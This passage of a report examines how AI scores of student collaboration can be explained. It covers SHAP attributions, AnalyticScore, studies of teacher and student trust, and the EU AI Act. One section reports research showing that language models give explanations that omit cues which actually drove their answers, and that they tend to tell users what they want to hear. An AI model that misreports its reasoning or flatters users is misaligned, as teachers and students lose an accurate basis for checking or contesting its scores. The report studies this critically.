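The model had the same F1 score for "regulating the script", which means organising the team around its instructions, as for "building shared understanding". Yet 18 of the 20 words for "regulating the script" counted against the label, and many of these counted in favour of the other two behaviours. The remaining two words were "02" and "ten", which have nothing to do with organising a team. The model appears to have reached this label largely by elimination. Wong and colleagues conclude that a model can classify well even when there is no reasonable explanation for its classifications.

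Their results also include the reverse case. The words for positive emotion, including "supportive" and "team", look sensible, but the model's F1 score for that label was only .400, on eight test remarks. A teacher who judged the three emotional labels by their words might well put too much trust in the least accurate one.

The words for negative emotion mostly look sensible too, with "impossible", "whatever" and some swearing. But they also include "wal", which BERT split from "walao", a word Wong and colleagues describe as a Singapore colloquial expression of surprise. "Wah", the second-strongest word on the list, is also common in Singapore, where people say it when they are impressed or dismayed. Both pushed the model towards "negative", so a group's dialect could make it look unhappier than it was.

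Attribution is most useful for finding faults like this. Wong and colleagues also found that "alcohol" counted in favour of three problem-solving labels, including "evaluating the solution", because the students had been talking about drink-driving while they worked on the road. A developer who sees this knows what to fix. Wong and colleagues doubt that the values would help teachers improve their practice, but think they could discourage them from relying too heavily on the model. Averages are also unreliable for rare words, and the list for behaviours drew on more than 800 different words in only 912 remarks.

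SHAP values are only as meaningful as the features they describe. For a classifier that takes counts of behaviours, such as the one Som and colleagues built, SHAP could show how much "leading" or "off task" contributed to a group's rating. The filter group could understand that more easily than a value for "wal". But the explanation would start from the behaviour codes, so it could not show that a coder had marked a student as off task when she was translating.

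### Reasons written by a language model

A list of weighted words is a poor way to explain a score to a seventh-grader. Written reasons with quotations, like those in CLARA, are easier to read. For the filter group, a language model might write that two members dominated the discussion, then quote three interruptions.

*CPVis* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) built such explanations into a dashboard for university programming classes. GPT-4o labelled the talk of 57 students in 19 groups, and teachers can point to a bar on the timeline to see the label, the model's certainty as a percentage, and its reasoning. The researchers added the percentages and reasons partly to make up for labelling errors. Two experienced instructors checked a sample and put the accuracy of the behaviour labels at about 90%. One of them started from GPT-4o's labels and changed those that seemed wrong, which probably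 raised the accuracy figure. The instructors also checked only the labels, and the model can give a reason that played no part in producing a correct label.

A language model's explanation of a score may not reflect how it reached that score, because it writes the explanation as it writes anything else, by choosing likely words to follow the text so far. If it has already given a group a 2, that text includes the transcript, the rubric and the 2. The model can then write what a sensible assessor would write about a group that scored 2, whether or not those considerations affected the score. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on such self-explanations, likewise states that the model has no access to information about how it arrived at its prediction. The paper adds that a faithful explanation requires separating the decision from the explaining, and that models also invent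 things and tend to tell users what they want to hear.

Asking for the reasons before the score doesn't solve the problem, because factors the reasons omit can still affect the score. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises the experimental evidence. Turpin and colleagues found that models often relied on hidden cues in a question but left them out of their step-by-step reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that newer reasoning models also seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers. In a classroom, the cue might be the length of the transcript or a few untranslated words of Spanish. The model could mark the group down for either and still justify the score by quoting three real interruptions. Even accurate quotations don't prove that the score would have been different without the quoted remarks.

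One way to find out is to delete the quoted passages and score the transcript again. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, did this with transcripts of elementary maths lessons, which models rated from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. This is not student collaboration, but it does involve long, messy classroom talk and a rubric. For BERT and similar models trained on the ratings, SHAP picked out the ten most influential sentences. Nine large language models named their own ten. The researchers then removed the sentences one at a time and recorded the average change in the score per removal. For six of the models, they also removed random sentences of similar length:

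| Scoring model | Who or what chose the sentences | Change per chosen sentence | Change per random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | .033 | .008 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | .022 | .008 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | .005 | −.006 |
| Qwen3 235B | the model itself | .039 | −.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | the model itself | .017 | −.008 |
| Mistral Small | the model itself | .003 | .002 |

Mistral Small was the most accurate language model at scoring, but the sentences it cited as evidence affected its score hardly more than random ones. SHAP and the language models also selected very different evidence, with only one or two sentences out of ten in common. Bueno and colleagues conclude that the reasons language models give don't reliably reflect how they scored, and that SHAP is a more stable basis for explanations.

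The study's results were mixed. The largest effect came from sentences that Qwen3 itself chose, so at least one language model could identify sentences that affected its score. The models that SHAP explained scored lessons poorly. Their average error was between .96 and 1.00 points, while giving every lesson the same middling rating would have produced an error of .96. SHAP could have correctly identified what affected those models' scores, but the scores conveyed very little about the teaching.

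When a model returns a separate paragraph of reasons for each criterion, a further question is whether it also assesses the criteria separately. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) examined the internal activity of 25 small language models as they scored answers from a Taiwanese test of academic English. The researchers had another model spoil 26 good answers on one criterion at a time, such as grammar, and two trained raters checked the results. They compared the scoring models' activity on the good and spoiled versions to find a pattern for each criterion, which they could then add to a model's activity during scoring. If the models assessed the criteria separately, adding the grammar pattern while they scored an answer with spoiled grammar should have helped much more than adding the vocabulary pattern.

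Across all the models, the matching pattern beat a mismatched one by only .007 points, or less than 2% of the effect. Most of the patterns affected the score generally, and the strongest was spelling and punctuation. A model like this could write one paragraph about grammar and another about vocabulary when a single overall impression had moved the score. Human raters do something similar, which testing specialists call a halo effect, and Huang and colleagues could not tell whether the models had merely reproduced it. Their models were also much smaller than those behind current products, had not been trained to follow instructions, and mostly agreed only modestly with human raters. The result may not hold for GPT-4.1 and CLARA's seven dimensions, but nobody outside OpenAI can check, because the test requires access to GPT-4.1's internal activity.

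Some evidence also supports written reasons. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports experiments in which other models tried to predict what a given model would do, with and without its explanations. The explanations improved predictions for every model studied, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, so they must contain information about how the models decide. But most of the wrong predictions stayed wrong, and having a model reason harder helped little. Larger proprietary models were not clearly better either, so the next model may not solve the problem for schools.

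All such tests have limits. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single run is weak evidence, and that asking for an explanation can change the answer. Some studies avoid these problems by testing whether a model's reasons are plausible. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025), for example, measures how similar models' reasons are to those of human raters. But a model could give the same reasons as a human and still have scored the work on its length.

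*The X-AIssessment Assistant*, by Keulemans, Meller and colleagues, describes a prototype that uses GPT-4o to explain scores for university essays. They concede that the explanations don't directly reveal how the model decided, but still count them as explainable AI in a broader sense because they aim to make the scores easier to understand. In that sense, the paragraph explaining a collaboration score can serve as a case for the score. A teacher can read the quoted interruptions, recall what she knows of the group, and decide whether they justify a 2. If they don't, she has good grounds to change the score, however the model produced it. But she can't use the paragraph to rule out an influence that it doesn't mention, such as the Spanish.

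### Scores that a teacher can recalculate

In 2023 the US National Center for Education Statistics held a contest to score written answers to maths questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). The contest measured accuracy by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects agreement for chance and counts a two-point miss four times as much as a one-point miss. A QWK of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *Automated Scoring of Constructed Response Items in Math Assessment* (Morris, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry that won a grand prize. On nine of the ten questions, its agreement with human raters was within .05 of the raters' agreement with each other.

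A separate prize was available to teams that could clearly interpret their models in terms of the construct they were measuring. *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (Kim, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) reports that no entry met the criteria. In an article that Sobieski (2023) posted to a mailing list, Mark Schneider and John Whitmer of the Institute of Education Sciences, the centre's parent body, wrote that none of the winners had satisfactorily explained the "magic" between prompt and answer. They also wondered whether human scorers could explain their own decisions any better.

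The outcome depends on how much explanation the judges require. In an earlier contest for reading questions, in 2021, judges screened each team's technical report for transparency, explainability and fairness before looking at accuracy. NAGB's *Committee on Standards, Design and Methodology* (2023), a briefing for the board that oversees NAEP, reports that 12 of the 15 entries passed. The most accurate entries used models like BERT, so documenting an opaque model well is evidently much easier than explaining its scores. Simpler technology didn't help in the maths contest either, where the only team that didn't use a language model missed the accuracy threshold on every question, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *NAEP Math Item Automated Scoring Data Challenge Results* (2023).

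Kim and colleagues responded by setting out what test takers, test developers and the users of test results need from an explanation. They arrived at four principles:

- Faithful: the explanation accurately reflects the computation that produced the score.
- Grounded: the computation starts from features that a person can understand and point to in the student's work.
- Traceable: the scoring consists of separate steps, each a well-defined piece of reasoning with stated inputs.
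- Interchangeable: a person could carry out any of the steps and substitute their own result for the software's.

By these standards, reasons that a language model writes on request fail the first principle, and values like those from SHAP can fail the other three. A teacher who objects to the effect of "wal" has no way to remove it and get a new score. Interchangeability also partly answers Schneider and Whitmer. Human raters may not know why they chose a score either, but a school can ask a second rater to do the same job and compare the results.

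Kim and colleagues built AnalyticScore, which has three phases, to show that the principles are workable. One of their test questions is how pandas and koalas are similar and how both differ from pythons.

In the first phase, a language model receives many students' answers to the question and lists 15 short statements that are common among them, such as "Pythons are generalists." It does not use any human scores at this point, and test developers can revise the list. In the second phase, a language model compares a student's answer with each statement. It gives a 2 if the answer directly paraphrases the statement, a 1 if it paraphrases only the main parts, and a 0 otherwise. The model writes out some reasoning before choosing, but the software discards it, so nobody can mistake it for an explanation. In the third phase, a simple statistical model adds up a weight for each label:

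η = Σ w(i, f(r, cᵢ))

Here *r* is the student's answer, cᵢ is the *i*th statement, and f(r, cᵢ) is the label of 0, 1 or 2. Each statement has its own weight *w* for each label. The total, η, measures the evidence for a high score. The student receives score *j* if η lies between two cut-offs, θⱼ ≤ η < θⱼ₊₁. The system learns the weights and cut-offs from answers that people have scored.

AnalyticScore still depends on an opaque model for its labels. No one can trace why the model gave a 0 for "Pythons are generalists," but a reader can check the label by looking for that statement in the answer. A person can then work out the score from the labels with a calculator.

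Kim and colleagues tested the system on ten exam questions in science and reading, which American students had answered in a few sentences each. Average QWK was as follows:

| Scorer | All ten questions | Science | Informational reading | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human scorers | .88 | .93 | .79 | .91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on scored answers and given the rubric | .78 | .82 | .76 | .68 |
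| AnalyticScore with GPT-4.1-mini | .72 | .78 | .68 | .60 |
| GPT-4.1, given the rubric and examples | .63 | .67 | .68 | .45 |

The trained Llama model was the best opaque method overall, and AnalyticScore came within .06 of it, a modest loss of accuracy for a score that people can check. AnalyticScore also did better on average than simply asking the much larger GPT-4.1 for a score, so an interpretable design is not always less accurate. But AnalyticScore trailed human scorers by .16, and by far more for literature. It came within .05 of the human figure, the margin used in the NAEP contest, on only one of the ten questions, while the Llama model did so on two.

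The labels are also less reliable when an answer only partially paraphrases a statement. Seven people with teaching experience and doctoral-level training labelled a sample of the answers, and Kim and colleagues compared the majority's labels with the models'. Agreement was high when a statement was absent, and moderate to high in most cases when the answer paraphrased it directly. It was much lower for partial paraphrases, with F1 scores from about .1 to .7 depending on the model and the subject. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the category being vague and rare.

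The same design could be used for the water-filter group. In this invented version, the software looks for four features of the discussion instead of 15 statements:

| Feature | Clearly present | Partly present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members build on each other's ideas | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Members ask for each other's views | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Members give reasons for their choices | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
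| The group uses everyone's contributions | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The software finds that the members clearly built on each other's ideas (1.2) and partly gave reasons (0.4). It finds no sign that they asked for anyone's views or used everyone's contributions. The total is 1.6. A rating of 2 starts at 0.8, a 3 at 2.0, a 4 at 3.0 and a 5 at 3.8, so the group's rating is 2.

The teacher plays back the recording and hears the fourth student ask several questions in Spanish, which the speech recogniser had missed. She changes "ask for each other's views" from absent to clearly present. That adds 1.0, and the new total of 2.6 gives the group a 3. She can also tell the students that making even partial use of everyone's contributions would have added another 0.5, for a total of 3.1 and a score of 4.

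If she had chosen "partly present", the total would have been 1.9 and the rating would have stayed at 2. The rating can therefore depend on the middle label, which was the least reliable in Kim and colleagues' study. The correction also depends on her playing back the recording. Other groups that spoke Spanish would keep their low ratings unless she checked them too.

AnalyticScore's results come from short written answers, and group talk would be harder to score. Kim and colleagues suggest extending the approach to computer programs and educational games, but they did not test it on conversation. Checking whether an answer contains "Pythons are generalists" requires reading only a few sentences. Judging whether one student built on another's idea requires at least two turns, and judging whether the group used everyone's contributions requires knowing who said what. Software often gets both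 the turns and the speakers wrong. AnalyticScore also learned its weights from more than 1,000 scored answers to each question, whereas Som and colleagues had 117 group tasks in total.

Kim and colleagues also warn that an interpretable system can create false confidence if nobody audits it. They had no access to the test designers' decisions, so they couldn't check whether their 15 statements captured what each question was meant to measure. In the invented example, the teacher might follow every step and still object that asking for views earns more points than giving reasons. Correcting a label would not resolve her objection, because the weights reflect how people rated earlier groups, and she would be disagreeing with those raters.

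## What explanations do for the teachers and students who read them

Suppose the dashboard tells the water-filter group that it got a 2 because its members interrupted each other 14 times and asked only two questions. The students could follow this perfectly and still think it unfair. They could also accept it, although the software had missed every question in Spanish. Studies of explanations measure at least four effects, and success with one is weak evidence of success with the others:

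| Effect | How researchers measure it | What it would mean for the filter group |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Questions about the score that have right answers or, less reliably, people's own ratings of how well they understand | The students can work out that one more question would have made the rating a 3 |
| Trust | Survey questions on whether the system seems accurate or fair | The students believe the 2 |
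| Appropriate reliance | Counts of how often people accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones | The teacher keeps a 2 that the group deserves and changes one that it doesn't |
| Learning | Tests or new tasks that people do later, without the tool | The students draw each other out more in their next project |

Trust is the easiest outcome to measure, because it takes only a few survey questions, and several of the studies of students measure only trust. The experimental evidence also comes from individual work, such as essays, short answers and maths tests, and groups may respond differently to an explained score.

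### Whether readers understand

Students form theories about how automatic graders work even if nobody tells them. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Hsu and colleagues in which students had mistaken beliefs about a grader, such as that it only looked for keywords. These beliefs often led them to answer in unhelpful ways. Similarly, a student who thinks a collaboration dashboard rewards talking time may just talk more.

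People can have all the information and still not understand it. *The Effects of Generative AI Agents and Scaffolding on Enhancing Students' Comprehension* (2024) reports a randomised trin which 117 university students interpreted charts of learning data. Some could ask an AI agent questions, some had an agent that asked them guiding questions, and some had guidance without an agent. The students whose agent asked questions understood the charts best, and the benefit lasted after the help had ended. CLARA's chat agent answers questions, and it may be worth having it ask them too. For example, before a teacher acts on a low score for communication, the agent could ask her which remarks support it.

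### Trust and the grade people expected

Reading a chart is different from reading a disappointing score of your own. In 2016, Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 learners in an online course who had graded one another's essays. An algorithm combined the grades and corrected for harsh or unreliable graders. Some learners saw only their final grade. Others also read a paragraph about the algorithm, and a further group saw the paragraph, their peers' original grades and the adjustments. The learners had graded their own essays too, so Kizilcec knew who had expected a grade more than two points higher. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 6, was as follows:

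| What learners saw | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Final grade and paragraph | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Final grade, paragraph and peers' original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among disappointed learners, the paragraph was associated with higher trust, but adding the original grades eliminated that gain. Kizilcec concluded that an interface should offer neither too little transparency nor too much.

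The results are less clear-cut than that conclusion. The gap between disappointed and satisfied learners closed in the middle row partly because satisfied learners trusted the system less there, although Kizilcec does not count this as an effect. The "trust" score was also an average of four answers, about understanding the calculation, its fairness, its accuracy, and trust in the peers who did the grading, so a learner who only understood the calculation better would have scored higher for trust.

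Later research on essay scoring supports the finding about expectations but not the one about explanations. *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust and Motivation* (Conijn, Kahr and Snijders, 2023) tested a written account of how a scoring system worked and a statement of its accuracy. Neither changed students' trust or motivation. The grade students received had a large influence, especially when it differed from the one they had given themselves.

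Orgill and colleagues ran another study, with 155 students in an introductory computing course. The students explained pieces of code in plain English and got feedback from a grader built on GPT-4. Of these, 81 randomly chosen students read that the developers had checked the grader on real student answers, that it was about as accurate as a human, and that it was occasionally wrong. They also took a quiz on this information and saw an accuracy figure beside each question. The other 74 were told only that an AI was grading them.

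On a scale from −2 to 2, the informed students rated the accuracy of the grading at 0.90 and the others at 0.59. But the informed students were not significantly more satisfied, and they were no more willing to let the grader mark their exams (0.78 against 0.84). The researchers had just told them that the grader was accurate and quizzed them on it, so their accuracy ratings may only have been repeating the message. The difference in accuracy ratings was also the only significant result in nine comparisons (p = .027), which can easily happen by chance.

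The accuracy figures also deserved some caution. The researchers aimed to check the grader on at least 20 answers per question, and a grader that gets 16 of 20 right could have a true accuracy between about 58% and 92%.

In April 2026, *The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring* reported that explaining the SHAP mechanism did raise trust in essay scores. Explanations therefore only sometimes raise trust, but both studies that measured expectations found that a lower-than-expected grade reduces it. A school could therefore raise trust in its dashboard just by making the ratings more generous.

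Favourable survey answers can't show whether students' confidence in an AI grader is justified. In *CoTAL* (2025), for example, 65% of students were confident that a language model would grade their future assignments accurately, and many liked seeing how it had awarded points.

### When the explained score is wrong

A teacher's trust in an AI score is useful only if it falls when the score is wrong. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) follows Lee and See in defining appropriate reliance as trust that matches what a system can do. Experimenters measure this by counting how often people accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones.

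Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, counted both. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel to judge whether tutors' remarks were effective praise, meaning praise for something specific that the student had done. GPT-4 supplied verdicts. Everyone judged 20 remarks under each of five conditions, and in each set the AI was wrong about four of them. Averaged over all 95 people, the results were:

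| Help from the AI | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors where the AI was right | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 24% | 71% |
| Verdict | 71% | 17% | 72% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 72% | 15% | 73% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 77% | 14% | 74% |
| Verdict, highlighting and reasons | 78% | 12% | 75% |

Written reasons made people significantly more likely to follow the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but did not significantly change overall accuracy. Highlighting had no significant effect on reliance. People spent ten to twelve seconds on each remark with written reasons, compared with six or seven with the verdict alone.

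GPT-4's reasons account for only part of the 77% error rate. The remarks it misjudged were also hard for people, who got 53% of them wrong without help. Seeing GPT-4's wrong verdict raised that rate by about 18 percentage points, and seeing its reasons as well raised it by another six or seven.

Whether the AI's reasons help on balance depends on how often the AI is right. In a set of 20 remarks, they prevented about 0.6 errors on the 16 that the AI had judged correctly and caused about 0.3 on the other four. If people responded in the same way to a worse AI, the benefit would disappear once it was wrong about a third of the time. The most accurate model for sorting talk into ten collaborative behaviours was wrong about half the time. People might learn to distrust an AI that was wrong so often. Chen and colleagues prevented this by making the first five verdicts correct, which a real dashboard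 cannot guarantee.

Wrong verdicts shown without an explanation misled trained tutors less often than panel members (66% against 76%). But the tutors also overruled more correct verdicts and were slightly less accurate overall.

Teachers expect to be more critical than this. In *Beyond Scores*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven practising teachers in China, and six said they would challenge an assessment system that contradicted their own judgement. However, a teacher who spent the half hour at other tables may not have formed a judgement of the group's work.

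Information about accuracy may not make people more cautious either. Three of the seven teaching assistants who tried the essay-scoring prototype built by Keulemans and colleagues were happy to leave language and formatting to the AI, and one said they could "almost blindly accept" its scores on these. They still preferred to use it for language after learning that it agreed with human markers less on language than on content. Four of the seven complained about how much explanation they had to read.

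Explanations seem to help more when people can check them. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while clickable sources helped people accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. CLARA provides this kind of source by linking its analysis to the transcript. But the links would not have helped the filter group, because its questions in Spanish were missing from the transcript.

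Some developers rely on agreement with human judges instead. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon describe the AI judges that their company, No More Marking, uses to compare pieces of children's writing. The AI agrees with a human about which piece is better 82–83% of the time, compared with about 85% for two humans. Humans still make a tenth of the judgements, which helps to expose serious disagreements. The company sells this service, but its argument for relying on agreement is reasonable when ranking essays in bulk. The argument is much weaker for a disputed rating of a single group.

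### Whether anyone learns

Students may produce better work without learning more. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 354 students in a university economics course. Teaching assistants wrote feedback on essays either alone or with AI suggestions that they could use, edit or ignore. With its suggestions, the AI highlighted the relevant sentences and gave a judgement on each rubric item. Students who received the AI-assisted feedback wrote revisions that were half a standard deviation better, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. The two groups' scores on a test after the revision did not differ significantly.

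Something similar could happen with collaboration. If the dashboard shows a group that it asked too few questions, the students may ask more next time, including pointless ones, and get a higher rating without listening to each other any better.

Errors in a student's favour may do the most harm to learning. Orgill and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues (2023), who deliberately built mistakes into an automatic grader. When the grader marked wrong answers as right, students learned less, because they were less likely to suspect an error. Marking right answers as wrong harmed only some students.

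*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found a similar divide in AI feedback on statistics exams. Students would quickly spot some errors, such as losing a mark for writing €0.30 instead of 30 cents, but would hardly notice a false explanation that was convincingly worded. A group that receives an undeserved 5 is likewise unlikely to ask its teacher to explain the score.

Teachers might also learn to assess better by reading explanations. Wei and colleagues built a platform called XIA for this purpose and tried it with 21 trainee teachers, randomly assigned to three groups of seven. In a single online session, the trainees judged from maths tests how well students had mastered certain topics, explored the platform, and then judged new students. While judging the new students, the control group had no tool, another group had statistics such as the difficulty of each question,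 and the full-support group had both statistics and explanations.

The explanations let trainees change a student's answers and see how the estimate of mastery changed. In one example, a student who got only the first of three questions right had an estimated mastery of 40%, but the estimate was 34% if the student got only the second right. Trainees could also enter their own estimate of mastery and see which answers a student at that level would probably give.

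| Change from before to after | Control | Statistics | Statistics and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in average error (mastery runs from 0 to 1) | .013 | .033 | .063 |
| Gain in reflection (7-point scale) | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Gain in self-regulation (7-point scale) | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Gain in assessment awareness (7-point scale) | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

Only the full-support group's error fell significantly, but the fall was not significantly larger than the control group's (p = .46), so the experiment does not establish that explanations made anyone more accurate. Trainees who saw explanations did score significantly higher than those who saw only statistics on assessment awareness, which covers their beliefs about what assessment is for. That result comes from a questionnaire with seven people per group, and Wei and colleagues rightly call their evidence preliminary.

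A more basic problem with the error figures is that the "correct" values came from the same kind of model that produces XIA's diagnoses. Nobody can observe mastery directly, so Wei and colleagues estimated it from a larger set of each student's answers. A trainee who copied XIA would therefore probably have looked accurate. One trainee put a student's mastery at 30%, saw that XIA would then predict every answer to be wrong, and began to doubt the 30% figure. The trainee may have been learning or only deferring to XIA. Finding out would require trainees to assess more students later without XIA, and a standard for checking their estimates that did not come from the same kind of model.

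### Planting errors and counting who catches them

A good test of an explained score would include planted errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used AI-written plans and drafts, with deliberate errors in three of the five tasks. Missing an error counted as over-reliance, and needless doubt about sound work counted as under-reliance. Participants' feedback was generally less accurate on the tasks with errors.

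How teachers treat sound ratings matters as much as how they treat faulty ones. Suppose a teacher reviews 20 collaboration ratings, five of them faulty, and changes four of the faulty ones. This looks excellent if she also changes only one of the 15 sound ratings. If she changes 12 of the sound ratings, she is rejecting 80% of both kinds, and the explanations are not helping her tell them apart.

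Reliance is harder to test with collaboration than with essays that contain planted errors. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* points out that reliance experiments assume a correct answer, and there may be none for a quality such as compatibility, on which CLARA's expert raters disagreed. Researchers could get round this by planting errors in the transcript. They could delete one student's questions, swap two speakers' names or add an interruption that never happened, and then let the software score and explain the altered version. The recording would show that the transcript was wrong, even if people disagreed about how well the students had collaborated.

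Some teachers should see only the rating, some the rating and the reasons for it, and some the rating, the reasons and a link to the recording. The errors should make some ratings too high and others too low, and the reasons should fit the rating even when it is wrong. In a pilot with volunteer teachers around Puget Sound, *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) found that teachers valued the AI's comments more than its scores and had to step in when the two didn't match. Such a mismatch reveals the error, so a wrong rating with matching reasons is a harder and more realistic test.

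The order of the cases could affect the result too. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) cites a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, which found that people quickly lose trust in an automated aid after seeing it make a mistake, but trust and rely on it more if they are told why mistakes happen. A teacher who learns that the recogniser can't handle Spanish might therefore trust the rest of the rating more than she should. Varying the order and telling only some teachers about known weaknesses would show whether this happens.

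### One student's explanation, another student's words

An explanation of an essay score describes one student, who knows the whole essay. Members of a group each remember part of their session, and together they may catch errors that one reader would miss. The girl who translated, for example, knows that she asked questions. But a confident member could also persuade the others to accept a wrong rating, so a planted-error test with students should count what each student notices alone as well as what the group decides. Members may also have expected different ratings, so the same explanation could reassure one and annoy another.

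The evidence for a group's score consists largely of things that particular students said, and in a group of four, removing the names does little to hide who they are. If the dashboard quotes three interruptions, everyone at the table will know who interrupted. If it shows that one member spoke for 4% of the time, they will know who that was, and may blame a student who was busy writing down the measurements.

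The closest evidence is Kizilcec's finding that learners disappointed by their grades trusted the system less when they could see the original grades their peers had given. Those learners were taking an online course, however, and did not have to keep working together in person. Their peers also meant the grades as judgements of the essay, whereas the students designing a water filter were talking to each other and did not mean their remarks as assessments.

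A designer could show each student only their own words and the group's totals. That would protect the others, but the score would be harder to check, because a student could not see which remarks had counted as interrupting her. If only the teacher saw the full evidence, she could check it for everyone, but she was at another table and would not know which questions were missing.

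## What the law and testing standards require

The law limits designers' and schools' freedom to choose what students see. In the European Union (EU), two laws apply to collaboration ratings. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, regulates AI systems according to the risks of their intended use. What both laws require depends largely on how a school uses a rating.

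Suppose the water-filter group's school is in Ireland and is choosing between two tools. The grading tool rates each group from 1 to 5, and the rating counts for a tenth of each member's project grade. The reflection tool shows the class its combined results, for example that groups asked fewer questions this week than last, and keeps no rating for any group or student. Both tools use the same microphones and language model.

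### Which tool is high-risk

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these by use, and point 3 includes systems for evaluating learning outcomes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define learning outcomes as including skills and competences as well as knowledge, so collaboration qualifies as a learning outcome.

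The guidelines treat only summative evaluation as high-risk, but this includes intermediate grades that feed into a final one. The grading tool is therefore high-risk if the project counts towards the final grade, even though the rating is only a tenth of the project grade. Tools that give feedback during learning fall outside the category. The guidelines' examples of these include platforms that track students' progress and give teachers insights, a description that fits the reflection tool reasonably well.

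The line between formative and summative assessment is less secure than the draft guidelines suggest. Annex III, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces as amended, covers the evaluation of learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". A tool that automatically sent weak groups to a remedial lesson would steer learning without grading anyone. The guidelines list this as one use of an evaluation, two paragraphs before they limit the category to summative assessment. They don't bind the courts, so a provider (the company that develops a tool and puts it on the market) should be wary of letting a "formative" tool decide what students do next.

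A provider can also argue that a system on the list poses no significant risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past human decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. None of these fits the grading tool. Under the guidelines, giving a score is more than a narrow procedural task, and evaluating a particular case is more than preparation. The exemption also excludes any system that profiles people, which means using automated means to evaluate personal aspects such as behaviour. Rating how students treated each other and including the result in their grades looks very much like profiling.

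Some components could be exempt on their own. The guidelines exempt a calculator that averages grades a teacher has already given, and they treat speech and text processing as preparatory work in admissions. A speech recogniser that only produced a transcript for the teacher to read and rate would have a good case for exemption. If the provider combines it with a scoring model, the Commission considers the combination one high-risk system.

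According to the guidelines, human involvement, such as a teacher's approval, "has no effect on the classification" of a system as high-risk, although it can help to show that a task is merely preparatory. An AI "first pass" that a teacher then approves, like the one Legend.org plans for American schools, would be high-risk in Ireland if it fed into final grades.

The reflection tool can become high-risk if the school has it reconfigured to show results for each group and teachers start grading from them. Under Article 25, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets out in full, an organisation that changes a tool's intended purpose in this way becomes its provider. The school would then need technical documentation, a quality management system and a conformity assessment, which few schools could produce. The original company must normally help, unless it clearly specified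 that customers were not to turn the tool into a high-risk system. Schools should check the contract for such a clause.

Either tool could also be high-risk if it identifies students by voice, whether or not it affects grades. Annex III lists remote biometric identification, which the Act defines as identifying people without their active involvement, typically by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Software that compares classroom speech with voice samples from the start of the year, as Chrzan and colleagues' system did, may fit that definition. The school would then need two competent people to confirm each identification before acting on it. The reflection tool doesn't need to identify speakers, so its provider can avoid the problem by leaving voice matching out.

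### What the provider and the school must do

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to give the school instructions that state its purpose, its tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. For the grading tool, these circumstances would include noisy rooms and a recogniser that handles only English. The provider must also report performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate", and describe what the system can do to explain its output "where applicable". These qualifications could allow a provider to disclose very little. For education tools, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to check the figures before the tool goes on sale.

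The instructions are for the school, which the Act calls the deployer. Article 13 gives students no right to them, even though the line about English may be what students most need to see.

Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A warning on the dashboard might meet this last requirement, but people can know about a bias and still have it. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, written reasons made people more likely to accept GPT-4's wrong verdicts. A link from each quoted interruption to the recording would do more to counter the bias, as would a control that let the teacher correct a label and see the new score.

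Under Article 26, the school itself must follow the instructions, monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Teachers lack that authority if they are not allowed to change a rating, and arguably lack the support if they have no time to play back a recording. The school must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. Using an English-only speech recogniser with students who speak Spanish to each other is hard to reconcile with that duty. Finally, the school must tell students that it is using the system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

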